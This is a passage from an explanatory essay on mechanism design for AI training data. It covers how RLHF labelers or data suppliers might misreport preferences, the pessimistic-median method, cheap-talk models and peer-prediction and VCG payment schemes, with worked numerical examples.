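5. In the first case, suppose the other four labelers rank the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The method picks the favourite, for a total reward of 1, when the second choice would give 4.99.
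6. In the second case, suppose all five labelers agree on some third answer and get almost nothing from the two that the method can pick. The total is then close to 0 when it could be 5.

The ratio in step 5 approaches 1/5 as the second choice becomes nearly as good as the first. Randomising does not help, because a later theorem by Gibbard says that a strategyproof random rule is a lottery over dictators and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose the five labelers have different favourites but the same second choice. A dictator's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives 4.95. If there are many possible compromises, a rule limited to two candidates will rarely include the right one.

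When no answer has a negative reward, a developer can reach the 1/k guarantee by picking a labeler at random and following that person's preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary RLHF can come close to such a lottery. They assume that labelers always pick the answer they prefer, that the same mix of people judges every kind of prompt, and that the model faces the same choices in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model chooses between two answers in proportion to the labelers' votes. Labelers gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an answer, because each vote counts only which answer they picked.

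In the example with two labelers, each would vote for a different answer, and the model would give A and B half the time each. Labeler 1 would gain nothing by lying, but the model would do no better than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such a lottery, compared with the best model, can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Those data contained no case of a nearly indifferent majority opposing a small group with intense preferences.

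With more than two answers, labelers can manipulate the result even when they only submit rankings, if the developer adds the rankings up. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, in which an answer scores a point for every answer ranked below it. Suppose one labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins 8 points to 7. If the first labeler moves B to last place, A wins 7 points to 6.

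### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the worst case by making stronger assumptions:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data cannot rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
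4. Train the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians in that set.

The crucial assumption is that the model can set each feature independently of the others. The only question for each feature is then how much of it to provide, as with the library's hours, and labelers who want more of it gain nothing by overstating how much they want. The example with two labelers violates this assumption because the model can add detail only by giving up friendliness. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, since a shorter answer usually has less room for detail.

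The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights may let a labeler gain by lying. The most a labeler can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour that a lie could produce, whereas in ordinary RLHF they need to cover only the best behaviour. The bound on the lost reward has one term that shrinks as the number of labelers k grows, and another, k√(d/n), that grows with k. If the number of labelers doubles, each must therefore make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

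Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best model as the numbers of labelers and comparisons increase. Their proof treats the median weight of a large group as close to its average, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but can be false if they are skewed. If 60 per cent of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −4, the median is 1 however many labelers there are, so the model provides as much of the feature as it can. But the average is −1, so providing as little of the feature as possible would maximize total reward.

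### Whether people behave this way

There is some evidence that people misreport to steer a statistical model. Besides the Zara managers, Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory experiment in which participants lied more under ordinary least squares than under a strategyproof method.

There is little direct evidence that labelers try to steer chatbots. Many may instead have no real opinion on what they are judging, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labelers from two data sets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped participants' choices after they had compared two texts, and the participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. People who do not remember which text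 they preferred are unlikely to be trying to steer the model.

These findings describe labelers in general, and a few with strong views could still behave strategically. Developers might not notice, because in Wu's experiments with reward models, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy measure. Taking medians would be a poor remedy for labelers without opinions, because it removes a motive for lying that they do not have.

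### Datasets that nobody can check

Sometimes one party supplies all of the data. Suppose a lender uses a loan broker's records of past borrowers, which it cannot check, to set a number w between 0 and 1, such as the weight its model gives to income. The true data would lead the lender to choose w*, but the broker prefers w* + b because a higher weight gets more clients accepted. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, analyse this situation using the "cheap talk" model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The broker, unlike an attacker who poisons data, wants the model to be fairly accurate. The lender knows about the broker's bias and allows for it.

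Let b be 0.1. If the lender took the data at face value, a broker whose data implied 0.3 would alter them to imply 0.4. If the lender then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the broker would add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports therefore cannot be trusted, but vague ones can. Suppose the lender considers every value of w* from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the broker's data reveal only whether w* is above or below some cutoff t. The lender chooses the middle of the range in each case, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. For the broker to report the right range, a broker exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so their ideal value has to lie halfway between the lender's two choices:

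t + b = ½ · [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ], so t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the lender chooses 0.15 if the broker reports the lower range or 0.65 if the broker reports the upper one. A broker whose w* is at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. A broker with w* = 0.2 wants 0.3 and prefers 0.15, and one with w* = 0.35 wants 0.45 and prefers 0.65, so neither gains by misstating the range.

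The cutoff is above 0 only if b is less than 1/4. With a larger bias, every broker would claim to be in the upper range, so the lender would learn nothing and always choose 0.5. A smaller bias allows more detail. Aryal and colleagues show that the broker can credibly distinguish n ranges if 2bn(n − 1) is less than 1, which gives two ranges when b is 0.1, three when it is 0.05 and seven when it is 0.01.

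With two ranges instead of none, the lender's mean squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031 and the broker's from 0.093 to 0.041. If the broker could prove that the data were honest, the lender's error would fall to zero and the broker's to 0.01.

The lender could also gain by committing to a rule in advance, as the council does when it announces that it will use the median. Suppose the lender promises to adopt whatever value the broker's data imply, up to a maximum of 0.9. The broker then asks for w* + 0.1 or the maximum, whichever is lower, and the lender's mean squared error is about 0.009. This works only if the broker believes the promise, because a lender that knows the broker's bias will be tempted to subtract 0.1 after seeing the data.

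Models with many parameters allow more honest reporting, because the two sides may disagree about only some of them. If the broker wants more weight on income but has no other bias, the broker's data can be exact about everything else, provided the rest tells the lender nothing about the right weight for income. Aryal and colleagues tested strategic reports on four real data sets with simulated biases. In 50 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the data and the type of model, the user did better with a strategic report than with one the learner ignored. The theory also requires each side to know the other's aims and the learner to know beforehand how likely each value is, which is a demanding assumption for a real lender and broker.

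### Paying labelers by comparing them with their peers

Developers can pay for honest reports instead of changing how they combine reports. An opinion has no correct answer to check against, so they can compare it with another person's opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several such schemes, the simplest of which pays two labelers when their answers match.

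Paying labelers when their labels match can discourage honest minority opinions. Suppose labelers find 20 per cent of a chatbot's answers harmful. A labeler who finds an answer harmful expects 40 per cent of the others to agree, while one who finds it harmless expects 15 per cent of the others to call it harmful. If every match pays the same, a labeler who finds an answer harmful expects to earn more by calling it harmless, because 60 per cent of the others will. The developer can correct this by paying more for matches on the rarer label, for example 5 for "harmful" and 1.25 for "harmless". The labeler who finds the answer harmful then expects 0.4 × 5 = 2 for honesty and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 for lying. One who finds it harmless expects about 1.06 for honesty and 0.75 for lying. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses this principle by rewarding a report for how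 well it predicts someone else's.

Honesty is the best choice here only if the other labelers are honest. A group can agree to call an answer harmful whenever the prompt begins with certain letters, chosen so that 20 per cent of answers get that label. Their reports always match, so they earn an average of 2 per answer, compared with 1.25 for honest labelers. They don't have to read the answers, and the developer still sees the usual share of each label. If the developer compares each labeler with a randomly chosen peer, the scheme pays off once more than a fifth of the labelers have joined it. By contrast, under absolute-error regression with one label per agent, if a group changes the fit by lying, at least one of its members ends up worse off.

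Even without collusion, the payment has to outweigh the labeler's interest in how the model behaves. A labeler who calls a harmful answer harmless loses 1.25 in expected pay, which would not deter an activist or a company that badly wants the chatbot to give such answers.

Dekel and colleagues consider a payment that takes this interest into account, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose each library resident values a squared error of 1 at £1. Without the third resident, the average would be 3, which costs the other two £2 in total. If the third resident honestly answers 9, the average is 5, which costs the other two £10, so the third resident pays £8. Answering 21 would move the average to 9, which is worth £16 to the third resident, but would raise the charge to £72.

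This mechanism is strategyproof for any loss function, but it too is vulnerable to collusion. If the second resident answers 5 instead of 4 and the third answers 8 instead of 9, the average is still 5. The third resident's charge falls from £8 to £4.50 and the second's from 50p to nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical in RLHF, and a developer would have particular trouble charging labelers for their opinions.

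When developers know the answers to some questions, they can mix these in with the rest and pay labelers a bonus for getting them right. Labelers who collude gain nothing by agreeing on such questions. But *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites research showing that these bonuses become very expensive when labelers can copy an AI's suggestions. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, carefully checking its answer improves a labeler's chance of a bonus by at most 5 percentage points. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each test question must then be at least 20 times the cost of checking, and at least 100 times if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time.
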